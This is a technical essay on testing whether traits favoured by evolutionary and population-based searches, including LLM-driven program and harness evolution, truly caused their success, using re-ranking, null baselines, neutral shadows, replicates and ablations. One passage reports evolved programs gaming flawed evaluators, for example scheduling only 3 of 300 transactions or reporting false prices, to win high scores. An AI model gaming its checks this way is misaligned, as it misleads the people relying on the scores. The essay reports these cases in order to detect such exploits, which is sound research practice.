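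Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and the three stages take 1, 10 and 100 units of compute per candidate. Testing all of them on the first task, 50 on the second and 5 at full size takes 2,000 units, compared with 100,000 for testing every candidate at full size. But if the best candidate at full size ranks 300th on the first task, it will be eliminated there, and the loss won't be detectable from the survivors' scores.

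### Re-ranking a sample at full horizon

A team can find out whether its proxy misleads by training a sample of candidates in full. The sample should include some of the search's rejects, chosen at random, as well as its leaders. For a trait of interest, it should also include candidates with and without it. The team trains each one for the full horizon at the full scale, scores it on held-out items, and compares the two rankings. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which *DSNAS* (2020) gives as

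τ = 2(C − D) / (n(n − 1)).

C is the number of pairs among the n candidates that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 15 candidates there are 105 pairs, so a tau of 0.6 means that the two rankings order 21 pairs differently.

A high tau can hide an important reversal. Suppose a search ranks twelve networks, with three that have a low learning rate first, three that have a high rate next, and six broken ones last. After full training, the two leading groups swap places and the order is otherwise unchanged. Only 9 of the 66 pairs have reversed, so tau is 0.73, even though the search misranked every pair of working networks with different learning rates. The team should therefore also report tau among the leading candidates and each trait's average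 advantage both in the search and after full training, and flag any trait whose advantage changes sign.

Searching a richer set of candidates can help more than ranking a poorer set accurately. *OPANAS* (2021), an architecture search for object detection, fully trained 15 sampled networks to check the scores they had received using weights borrowed from a large network. With a more densely connected large network, the correlation between these scores and the fully trained results fell, but the detector's accuracy rose.

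Tau is imprecise when there are few candidates. For two unrelated rankings, its standard deviation is about 0.19 with 15 candidates and about 0.10 with 50. Randomness in training also lowers tau, even if the horizon makes no difference. The team can measure this effect by fully training the same candidates twice with different random seeds. If tau is only 0.7 between those two rankings and 0.65 between the short and full rankings, the proxy accounts for little of the disagreement.

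The extra compute depends on how much a full training run takes. In Dalibard and Jaderberg's ImageNet set-up, one run took about 4 core-days on Google's TPU chips, so a search with 50 workers took 200. Re-ranking 15 candidates would add 60 core-days with one run each and 180 with three. For PBT, the team could instead save both networks at ten of the copying decisions, switch off copying, and train all twenty networks to the end. If half the training remained on average, this would take about 40 core-days. Both networks in a pair need the same final decay of the learning rate, or the one with the lower rate will have an unfair advantage when they are compared.

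Program searches can be harder to check. According to *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), one run of the search for Lion evaluated 30,000 programs, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them at full scale. Researchers may also use less compute for the reference ranking itself. *Towards Efficient Few-shot Graph Neural Architecture Search via Partitioning Gradient Contribution* (2025) reports training 180 architectures for 100 epochs and comparing search methods on 50 of them, but with the dataset cut to 30% of its size to save compute. Its correlations therefore describe performance on the smaller dataset.

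Re-ranking is infeasible when a team can afford only one full-size run, as with a very large language model. The team can still compare rankings at several smaller scales to see whether a trait's advantage shrinks as the scale grows, which would warn that it may not hold at full size. An advantage that stays stable across these scales can still reverse at a larger one. PBT's lead over random search on Walker2D, for example, appeared at 50 million steps and had reversed by 1 billion. Without a full-scale comparison, the team can claim only that the trait helps up to the largest scale it tested.

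## Comparison with frozen models, random search and unselected populations

Re-ranking shows whether a trait's advantage lasts to the end of training, but not whether the same pattern would have appeared without the supposed cause. Experimenters test that with null runs. Some leave out training, to show how much apparent change comes from noisy measurement. Others keep the language model and the budget but stop choosing parents by score, to show how much the model achieves without selection. A third group lets a population reproduce at random, to show how far a useless trait can spread by luck.

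### A model that never trained

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied self-training, in which a language model writes solutions to problems and then trains on those that pass a filter. Researchers increasingly judge such methods by the individual problems a model gains and loses, because an average can hide the losses. To see how many gains and losses appear by chance, Xu and colleagues ran the same tests more than once on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B.

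One test used 200 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, with one answer per problem. The model always chose the most likely next word, so it should have repeated its answers exactly. Instead, it appeared to start solving 6 problems and stop solving 9. Most such changes occur because the server processes many requests together, and the arithmetic varies slightly with the batch. In a direct check, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between two passes with 64 requests in progress at once, and 4 changed when the requests went one at a time. Xu and colleagues therefore drew 128 answers per problem and recorded a change only when the success rate crossed a band from 41% to 59%. This reduced the number of changes in the same comparison from 15 to 1.

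They also examined a statistic meant to detect new abilities, which counts a problem as newly reached if the model failed all 128 attempts before training and solved it at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. On 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, the untrained model failed every attempt at 25 problems in one evaluation, then "newly reached" 7 of them in the next. This happens by chance because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

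All seven problems had exactly one correct answer in 128, so requiring two brings the count down to zero on this pair of evaluations. But a single pair gives only a noisy estimate of the null. Each of the study's training runs began by evaluating the same untrained model, which gave Xu and colleagues eleven evaluations and 110 ordered pairs without running any extra evaluations. Across those pairs, 5.8% of the unreached problems passed the two-answer rule, and 13.6% did in the worst pair. One self-training run had scored 4.8%, which is below the 5.8% null but would have looked like a small real effect if the null were taken to be zero. Four evaluations would have been too few, since different sets of four put the null anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. With nine, the estimate stayed within 2 points of the value from all eleven.

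Xu and colleagues then gave up thresholds. They pooled the eleven evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and compared it with the 128 attempts after training, using Fisher's exact test. Given the total number of correct answers, this test calculates the probability that at least as many as observed would fall among the later attempts if training had changed nothing. If the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it once, the probability is 8.3%, because the later attempts make up 128 of the 1,536 total. If the trained model solved it twice, the probability is 0.7%. Because sixty problems offer sixty chances of a lucky result, the researchers also tightened the criterion so that, on average, no more than 5% of the reported improvements should be false. As a check, they treated each untrained evaluation in turn as if it had come after training.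 The test reported no improvement in any of the eleven cases.

Some effects remained after this comparison. Training on the solutions of a stronger model improved performance on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, while self-training improved performance on zero to two. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the two main self-training methods lost 106 and 88 problems that the model could solve before, compared with a median of 8 in matched comparisons of the frozen model. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the run that lost 106.

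The experiments used one model family, a short course of training and no population. The null for a search must also include the winner's curse. To measure this, an engineer could run the whole search with identical copies of the incumbent in place of new proposals. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of four copies will score about 4.1 points above their average, so a measured lead of that size would not be evidence that the proposals differ.

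### Searching without choosing parents by score

A frozen model produces nothing new, so it cannot show what selection contributes. For program search, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) proposes two baselines that produce new programs.

The first, random sampling, sends the same prompt to a language model again and again, runs all the programs and keeps the best. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, builds on earlier work:

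1. The model writes 20 programs.
2. The software picks three at random from those that ran without error and adds them, with their scores, to the prompt.
3. The model writes 20 more, and the cycle repeats for ten generations before starting again from scratch.

The software uses scores only to choose the final winner. Some selection may remain in the second baseline, because the prompt includes three scores and the model can build on the best program. But a program with a high score is no more likely than any other working program to appear in the next prompt.

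Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, for the comparison. They tested each method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with $20 of calls to Gemini 2.5 models per problem and the same prompts, which contained little mathematical advice. The table gives the best bound each method found. It also includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, though these probably took a much larger budget.

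| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
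| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Random sampling beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, so the comparison is rough, but sequential sampling seems about level with it and random sampling somewhat behind.

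The aim of the Heilbronn problem is to place eleven points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Of the two baselines, random sampling reached 0.0334 and sequential sampling reached 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve. Building on earlier programs seems to have helped here, even though the software chose them without regard to score.

An engineer can use such a baseline to study traits as well as scores. For example, if 90% of an evolved population calls a certain optimisation library and 85% of the programs from sequential sampling do too, the language model's tendency to use that library is enough to explain why it is so common, even if it did not raise fitness.

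Both baselines also did well on other tasks. In ten machine-learning competitions, each with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six, and random sampling did so in two. Almost no program ran at the first attempt, so both baselines needed an extra step in which the model fixed its errors. On ten hard optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may lose time by editing parts of files instead of rewriting them, or may follow a poor early direction for too long.

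#### Hints and search spaces

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known total radius, suggests putting larger circles near the centre, and names a suitable optimisation package. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in three out of three runs with this prompt and in one out of three with a minimal prompt. These are too few runs to measure the effect of the hints precisely. If the hints had no effect, a difference this large in their favour would still arise by chance one time in five.

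However, when Gideoni and colleagues gave the baselines the same prompt, including the hints, random sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. They suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints in response to mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tended to make. If each system in a comparison runs with its own prompt, gains from human-written hints may be attributed to the search algorithm.

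The definition of the problem mattered more than the choice of search method. On the uncertainty inequality, every method stopped at 0.3521 when the programs could set only the first four coefficients of a function built from Hermite polynomials, a standard family of curves. Gideoni and colleagues extended this to eight coefficients and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482. Searching within the old definition had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, so the new definition gained about twenty times as much. Narrowing the circle-packing problem also limited the result. With a maximum radius of 0.1, all three methods found the same packing, which scored 2.514. Winners may therefore all share a feature because the search space contained no good alternative.

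#### Agent scaffolds

A scaffold is a program that arranges several calls to a language model, for example by asking a question ten times and taking the most common answer. Testing a scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, so searches tend to use few questions. Gideoni and colleagues compared random sampling with ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, another system that designs scaffolds. They ran the searches on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, asking each three times, and tested the resulting scaffolds on AIME 2025.

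Random sampling appeared to produce the best scaffold of the three methods. All three lost more than 10% in accuracy on the test, while hand-made majority voting lost about 5% and scored higher than all of them. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that would not explain why the searches lost so much more accuracy than majority voting. When the researchers evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, scores on the original questions also fell, and the apparent difference between methods disappeared. A single run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a single run of the random sampling scaffold with probability 0.49.

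These scaffolds had won largely because of the winner's curse, so an engineer who studied their code to explain their success would have been studying noise. Gideoni and colleagues improved the results with a two-stage evaluation, in which they re-tested the leading scaffolds with more repetitions and chose the one most likely to beat all the others in a single run. Random sampling then found a scaffold about as good as a ten-way majority vote.

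### Equal budgets, and where evolution still wins

Twenty dollars is a modest budget, and evolution may need longer runs to show an advantage. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets. They point to later work on mathematical proofs, in which a very simple pipeline competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But the budget can change which method does best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks with many combinations of run length and number of runs. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

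Papers usually measure the search budget in candidate programs, but an evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, and it grows as the search goes on. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, measured the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. With gpt-5-mini, one evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for one independent sample. A comparison with equal numbers of programs had therefore given evolution about six times the compute.

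The study replayed 600 logged runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, and drew 8,000 independent programs per task for comparison. Smaller experiments repeated parts of the comparison with two other models. The table shows the range, across the three systems, of evolution's best score divided by independent sampling's best score at equal token cost.

| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
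|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
| Planning data broadcasts (Cloudcast) | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| Serving language models (PRISM) | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

With gpt-5-mini, evolution either lost or won by at most 5% in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and system. One pairing on transaction scheduling had a ratio of 5.06 before the researchers checked the programs. The evaluator had accepted its winning program even though it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The ratio fell to 1.02 when such programs were excluded.

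Correcting for tokens changed the results much less than removing that exploit did. With the faulty programs removed, the average ratio with gpt-5-mini was 1.09 at equal numbers of programs and 1.07 at equal tokens. With Gemini, the corresponding ratios were 1.31 and 1.30. Extra independent samples added little by then. The last doubling of the sampling budget raised the best score by less than 4% on every task, and not at all on circle packing. The evolutionary runs, by contrast, were still improving when the comparison ended.

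These results are good evidence that evolutionary search can improve on independent sampling. The advantage on Heilbronn appeared with all three systems and two language models, and with Gemini, evolution did better on every task tested, by an average of 30%. Oved and colleagues note that their margins are lower bounds, because the comparison stopped when the independent samples ran out. A few per cent can also matter a great deal in some problems. In Gideoni and colleagues' circle packing results, random sampling was within 0.2% of the best packing.

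Independent sampling, however, leaves out both selection and inheritance, so the 30% combines the benefit of choosing good parents with the benefit of inheriting from any parent. Sequential sampling's success on Heilbronn suggests that inheritance may account for much of the 30%. Oved and colleagues did not test a search that edits randomly chosen parents, which would have separated the two benefits.

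Developers of evolutionary systems have also begun to match budgets. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports better and more stable results than its baselines with equal budgets on mathematical problems and on code for graphics processors, with five runs per setting. The system builds on OpenEvolve by requesting several different programs in one call, varying the number according to recent progress, and optionally dividing an existing stock of programs among separate sub-populations. Its lead over OpenEvolve would be evidence that these features help, but would not show how much selection by score contributes to either system's results.

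### Evolving an agent's harness

A harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. In harness evolution, a second agent reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the harness, and the version with the best results is selected. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares harness evolution with retrying each task using an unchanged harness. Every method had five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks with automatic tests. The figures are averages over three models.

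| Method | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|
| Fixed harness, independent attempts | 82.0% |
| Fixed harness, each attempt revises the last | 87.1% |
| Evolving harness | 79.0% |

A single attempt with the original harness solved 67.6% of the tasks. Five attempts with that harness raised the figure by 14 points, so the 11-point difference between a single attempt and the 79.0% can't be credited to the evolved harness. A single attempt with the best evolved harness solved 69.7%, but those tasks had also guided the search. Wang and colleagues then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose among them on 10 more, and tested the chosen ones on the remaining 34. The evolved and original harnesses both solved 63.2%, though a test on only 34 tasks could have missed a real gain of a few points.

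The same study found that revising the harness did help a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it revised its play under a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could also revise its stored memory, and 77.5 when it could rewrite the whole harness. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three conditions. Both models had the same limit on actions in every condition, so extra attempts cannot explain the gains.

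Wang and colleagues suggest that these games leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench, depend more on special tools, and give detailed feedback. But each game had its own harness, which the agent revised in a single sequence and which was scored on the same game that guided the revisions. The result supports accumulated revision on long, unfamiliar tasks, but does not address selection within a population. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that population search is poorly suited to harnesses because each additional candidate requires another full run of the agent.

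### Random births and deaths

High scores are only indirect evidence about why a trait spread. Researchers in artificial life, who study evolving populations of simple programs, have a more direct control. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, worked with Echo, a computer model by John Holland in which agents gather resources, fight, trade, mate, and reproduce when they have enough. Alongside each run, they kept a second population that they called a neutral shadow:

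1. When an agent is born in Echo, a randomly chosen member of the shadow reproduces.
2. When an agent dies in Echo, a randomly chosen member of the shadow dies.
3. Offspring in the shadow mutate at the same rate as in Echo.

The shadow therefore has the same number of births and deaths as Echo, at the same times, but nothing a genotype (an agent's full set of inherited instructions) does in the shadow can contribute to its success. Events in the shadow do not affect Echo.

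Bedau and colleagues gave each genotype a counter that rose by one for every time step it existed. When agents interacted often and paid a high tax on their resources, Echo's genotypes lasted much longer than those in the shadow. Beyond about 210,000 time steps, a surviving genotype was more likely to come from Echo than from the shadow, and they used this as the threshold for evidence of adaptive value. When interactions were rare and the tax was low, Echo's genotypes lasted no longer than the shadow's. When mutation almost never happened, a single genotype dominated each population indefinitely and its counter kept rising in both Echo and the shadow, so long survival alone did not show that a genotype was useful.

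A shadow of a model population takes almost no computation, because its members can be labels that need no training. It needs only the log of copying events. Whenever PBT overwrites one network with another, the shadow overwrites a random label with a copy of another random label. An engineer can run a thousand shadows on a laptop and count how often a trait with the same starting share rises as far as the real trait did. This also works where the formula for complete takeover does not apply, for instance if the run stopped early or the population changed size. If a language model sometimes adds the trait to programs that lack it, the shadow should add it at the same rate.

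A trait that spreads further or faster than it does in nearly all the shadow populations probably did not spread by drift. It may still have been a passenger, like the useless trait T in the ten-model example. The comparison is evidence that selection favored the lineage, but it doesn't indicate which of its traits mattered.

### Six populations instead of one

A neutral trait that starts in k of N members takes over with probability k/N. If it starts in 4 of 10, it takes over 40% of the time, so a single takeover is very weak evidence that selection favored it. By chance alone, such a trait would take over in both of two independent populations 16% of the time, in all of three 6.4% of the time, and in all of six 0.4% of the time. It would take over in at least five of six 4.1% of the time.

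The test needs fewer runs when the trait starts in a smaller share of the population. The engineer's low learning rate began in three of twenty networks, so its chance of taking over by luck is 15%, and it would take over in three out of three runs by luck only 0.3% of the time. But a mildly useful trait is also more likely to die out by chance when few members have it.

These probabilities assume that the engineer picked the trait before the runs began. If she noticed it because it took over in the first of six populations, only the other five count as a test, and the probability rises to 1%. If she tracked 250 neutral traits that each started in 4 of 10 members, she should expect about one to take over in all six populations.

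Repeating the run does not rule out hitchhiking if the trait is paired with the same useful feature each time. Suppose all six populations start from the same ten networks, and one of the four with the trait also has by far the best weights. Its descendants will win every time and carry the trait with them, so hitchhiking alone would produce six takeovers out of six. If the trait is a low learning rate, the engineer can prevent this by assigning it to different networks at random in each run. A useless rate would then be paired with the best weights in only k/N of the runs. She cannot do this with code that a language model writes. If the model habitually writes a useless line next to a useful one, the two will appear together in every population.

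Repeating runs also does not expose a flaw in an evaluator that all the runs share. Oved and colleagues checked logged runs on PRISM, whose evaluator would accept a program that served only 2% of requests. In 22 of 120 independent runs, the best-scoring program failed a check of how many requests it served. On transaction scheduling, three separate runs ended with programs that skipped most of the transactions, and in the worst run the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same exploit. Rerunning a suspicious program may not help either. Some Cloudcast programs supplied false prices for sending data and got the same false score each time the researchers ran them. The researchers found the error only when they compared those prices with those in the real network.

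## Removing, transplanting and replaying a trait

When the same traits appear together in every run, an engineer can separate their effects by changing one trait and leaving the rest of the model alone. A regression can control only for measured traits, but two models that are identical except for one trait have no unmeasured differences, so any difference in their scores comes from either that trait or noise.

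### The two-by-two design

The engineer needs the evolved model that carries the trait (the champion) and an ancestor saved before the trait appeared. She inserts the trait into a copy of the ancestor and removes it from a copy of the champion, then scores all four models on the same items, none of which were used in selection. The selection set would make the trait look more useful than it is, because the champion won partly by luck on that set and almost any change to it would lose some of that luck.

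Here are two possible results, in per cent correct.

| Case | Ancestor | Ancestor with trait | Champion without trait | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60.5 | 69.5 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 64 | 70 |

In both cases the champion beats its ancestor by 10 points, and the search log would look the same. In case A, the trait adds half a point to either model and the rest of the champion accounts for the other 9.5. In case B, the trait adds nothing to the ancestor and 6 points to the champion. It might be a routine that picks the best of several draft answers, which is useless in an ancestor that writes only one draft. The difference between the two effects is called the interaction:

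(70 − 64) − (60 − 60) = 6.

In case A it is zero. With an interaction this large, the trait has no single share of the 10 points. An engineer who wants to simplify the champion needs to know the trait's effect in the champion, while one who wants to reuse the trait in a new model should give more weight to its effect in the ancestor.

Biologists often run only half of this design. Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016), in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*, point out that a mutation's presence in an evolved lineage does not prove that it helped, because it may have hitchhiked. Biologists usually address this by testing each mutation alone in cells otherwise like the ancestor. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations* reports such tests on evolved yeast, in which only one or two mutations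 per clone clearly raised fitness, however many the clone carried. The others may have been hitchhikers, may have had effects too small to detect, or may have helped only in combination. Tests in the ancestor cannot separate a hitchhiker from a mutation that behaves like the trait in case B, since both have no effect there. *The Fitness Consequences of Aneuploidy Are Driven by Condition-Dependent Gene Effects* describes an extra chromosome that had reached 13% of a yeast population but lowered fitness when tested on its own. It too may have hitchhiked or helped only in combination.

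Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, came closer to the full design. One of twelve laboratory populations of *E. coli* had evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, through a mutation that switched on a transporter gene. The researchers inserted an engineered version of the mutation into a strain that had since lost it. Fitness rose by 2.4%, close to the 2.2% advantage of the natural mutation, so the insert was a fair substitute. Every comparison strain received the same insert without the transporter gene, so any fitness loss from the insertion itself cancelled out.

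In the original ancestor, the insert raised fitness by about 1.0%, near the limit of what the test could detect. It lowered fitness in 11 of 23 other strains from the population's history, in five of them by more than 20%. Testing only the ancestor and the final strain would have suggested a mild benefit throughout. An engineer who wants to know why a trait took so long to spread should therefore test some intermediate ancestors too.

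Both of their controls carry over to model searches. After removing a piece of code, the engineer can put it back and check that the score recovers. She can also make a sham edit, such as adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to a prompt, to see how much the score changes just from adding a sentence.

### How many items the test needs

The half-point effect in case A is expensive to measure. Suppose the engineer wants a standard error of 0.25 points, so that the effect is two standard errors from zero. At 65% accuracy, a score on n items has a variance of 0.65 × 0.35/n. If the two versions answer different items, the variance of the difference is twice as large, and she needs

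n = 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.0025² ≈ 73,000 items per version.

If both versions answer the same items, only the items on which their verdicts differ add to the variance. When 5% of verdicts change, she needs

n = 0.05 / 0.0025² = 8,000 items.

On average the trait would then fix 220 answers and spoil 180. A true effect of half a point would pass the usual 5% significance test only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 16,000 items. With 600 held-out items, as in Hu and Tang's experiments, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, so the test would have little chance of detecting the effect. The interaction in case B is far easier to detect. If 5% of the ancestor's verdicts and 10% of the champion's change, about 650 items are enough to put the interaction four standard errors from zero.

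Pairing helps less when answers vary at random. Xu and colleagues saw 8% of verdicts change between two passes of the same untrained model, and at that rate the number of items needed rises from 8,000 to 12,800. If inserting the trait requires retraining, random variation between training runs adds an error that testing more items can't reduce. If identical training runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the engineer needs eight runs with the trait and eight without it to bring that part of the standard error down to 0.25 points.

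### Taking an evolved architecture apart

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) applied both halves of the test to every change that a search had made. The search began with copies of the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and evaluated about 25,000 programs, scoring each by its prediction error after a fixed amount of training compute. The researchers called the winner Primer. One at a time, they inserted each of its changes into the original Transformer, then removed each from Primer. They did this in the software library used for the search and again in a second library.

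The best of 25,000 candidates contained useless and harmful changes as well as helpful ones. Three changes helped in every comparison. One squares the output of ReLU, a common step that sets negative values to zero. Another lets the attention mechanism blend each position's signals with those of its close neighbours. The third widens one of the layers, but it was less effective in larger models. Making two parts of the attention mechanism share weights was generally harmful, and several other changes, such as multiplying internal values by −1.12, made no meaningful difference.

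So and colleagues also built Primer-EZ, a Transformer with only the first two changes. The table gives perplexity (lower is better), with equal training compute in each row. The version of Primer tested here already leaves out the inert changes, the wider layer and a step that works only on text of fixed length. The larger models also used the second library.

| Test | Original Transformer | Primer | Primer-EZ |
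|---|---|---|---|
| Search task, first library | 35.44 | 33.77 | 33.53 |
| Search task, second library | 23.30 | 22.71 | 22.62 |
| Larger model, web text | 20.61 | 19.82 | 19.83 |
| Larger model, books | 16.39 | 15.96 | 15.84 |

Primer-EZ did as well as or slightly better than Primer, so the changes it dropped were not needed. The gains on other text and in another library make it unlikely that the two remaining changes helped only on the search task.

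Removing traits in groups, as Primer-EZ does, can reveal effects that removing them one at a time would miss. If a program checks its answer twice, deleting either check may change nothing, even though deleting both would do damage. Harmful passengers can also be too weak to detect individually. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* discusses a study that tested 116 hitchhiking mutations in yeast and found about 80% neutral and only about 3% clearly harmful. The paper argues that many of the "neutral" ones probably do slight harm that adds up. Suppose a champion carries twenty passengers that each lower its score by 0.1 points. Detecting one of them would take 25 times as many items as detecting a half-point effect. If their effects add up, removing all twenty would raise the score by 2 points. About 1,000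 paired items give a standard error of 1 point when 10% of verdicts change.

### Which part of population-based training helps

An experimenter can also remove parts of the search procedure. Jaderberg and colleagues did this with agents that learn to play 3D games. In one version of PBT, weak agents copied the weights of strong ones but kept their own fixed hyperparameters. In another, agents copied and altered hyperparameters but kept their own weights. The table compares these two versions, full PBT and random search, each with a population of 20 agents.

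| Game level | Random search | Weights only | Hyperparameters only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match memory task | 42.6 | 56.0 | 14.5 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 34.6 | 33.2 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 56.3 | 44.2 | 87.5 |
| Maze with a random goal | 82.2 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 96.1 |

Copying weights alone did 5% better than random search on average over the four levels, adapting hyperparameters alone did 23% worse, and doing both did 22% better. This resembles case B, because the combined gain is much larger than the separate effects would suggest. A likely reason is that an agent may copy a learning rate that suits well-trained weights but not its own weaker ones. But the published figures have no error bars, and much of the 23% loss comes from a single level.

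Jaderberg and colleagues also trained new agents with the final hyperparameters from PBT. Full PBT did better, which they attribute to its changing the hyperparameters during training. Copying only the final low learning rate into a new project may therefore work poorly. But the new agents lacked both the copied weights and the earlier hyperparameters, and either could explain the gap. Training new agents from scratch with the whole schedule would distinguish the two explanations. In Dalibard and Jaderberg's ImageNet experiments, FIRE PBT's schedule was enough, since new networks trained with it did about as well as the evolved ones.

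Doulazmi and colleagues removed hyperparameter tuning. All 32 agents kept the same default settings for the whole run, and selection could only copy weights. The baseline was 32 agents that trained independently, and each experiment ran with seven random seeds. PBT still beat the baseline on two of the simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Differences in learning rate cannot explain this result, because all the agents used the same learning rate.

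The gain came from luck in exploration. One agent finds a better way to run by chance, the software copies that agent, and the whole population continues from there. The agent does run better, so this differs from a lucky score. Doulazmi and colleagues averaged each fitness score over 512 episodes, which made lucky scores unlikely. They conclude that a "non-negligible share" of the gains from population methods comes from luck in exploration and not from good tuning.

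Copying weights did not always help. PBT sometimes fell behind the independent agents even with fixed hyperparameters, which Doulazmi and colleagues attribute to a loss of diversity. MF-PBT, which selects at several frequencies, improved performance significantly. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, PBT did worse when it also tuned hyperparameters, which fits the earlier evidence on greedy learning rates. A run with fixed hyperparameters is therefore a useful baseline for testing whether PBT's success comes from the settings it found.

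*Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026) reports a similar test of a program search called AntEvolve. One version mutated the same initial program every time, and another stopped using scores to select programs. Both reached clearly lower training scores than the full system. Versions like these could separate the benefit of inheritance from that of selection, but the researchers ran each one only once because of the cost. These searches vary a lot from run to run, so the results are only suggestive. Training scores may also overstate the full system's lead.

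### Replaying program searches

In May 2026, Pelleriti and colleagues released EvoTrace, a dataset of search traces, and EvoReplay, a package for rerunning parts of those traces. EvoTrace covers 121 runs of four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contests. Five language models wrote the changes, and each run lasted 100 iterations.

The researchers sorted the edits into nine types:

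- changing numerical settings
- refining an existing routine
- replacing a core algorithm
- adding a component
- making the code faster
- fixing a bug
- adding or dropping an outside library
- removing a component
- reorganising the code without changing what it does

A language model did the labelling. It gave exactly the same labels as a human on 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits.

Changes to numerical settings were the most common type, but some other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that involved an outside library, 1.61 times for faster code and 1.55 times for a new core algorithm. These figures are correlations, and they have the hitchhiking problem within single edits, because 67% of edits had two or more labels. One edit, for example, imported two optimisation libraries and also replaced the whole algorithm. Outside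 libraries were also the only category on which the model's labels and the human's agreed poorly.

#### Running the same prompt again

Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 points at which a search had found a new best program and sent the saved prompt from each to a language model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible, although the program is not.

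The 76% does not establish this, because it compares scores and not gains. Suppose a parent program scores 75, its child scores 100 and the replays score 76. The replays have 76% of the child's score but only 4% of its improvement. A better measure would be

(replay − parent) / (child − parent).

In one published example, the replays reached 96% of the original's score, yet Pelleriti and colleagues describe the pattern as a return to the parent. The winner's curse would also cause some shortfall, since each original program was included in the sample because it was the best so far.

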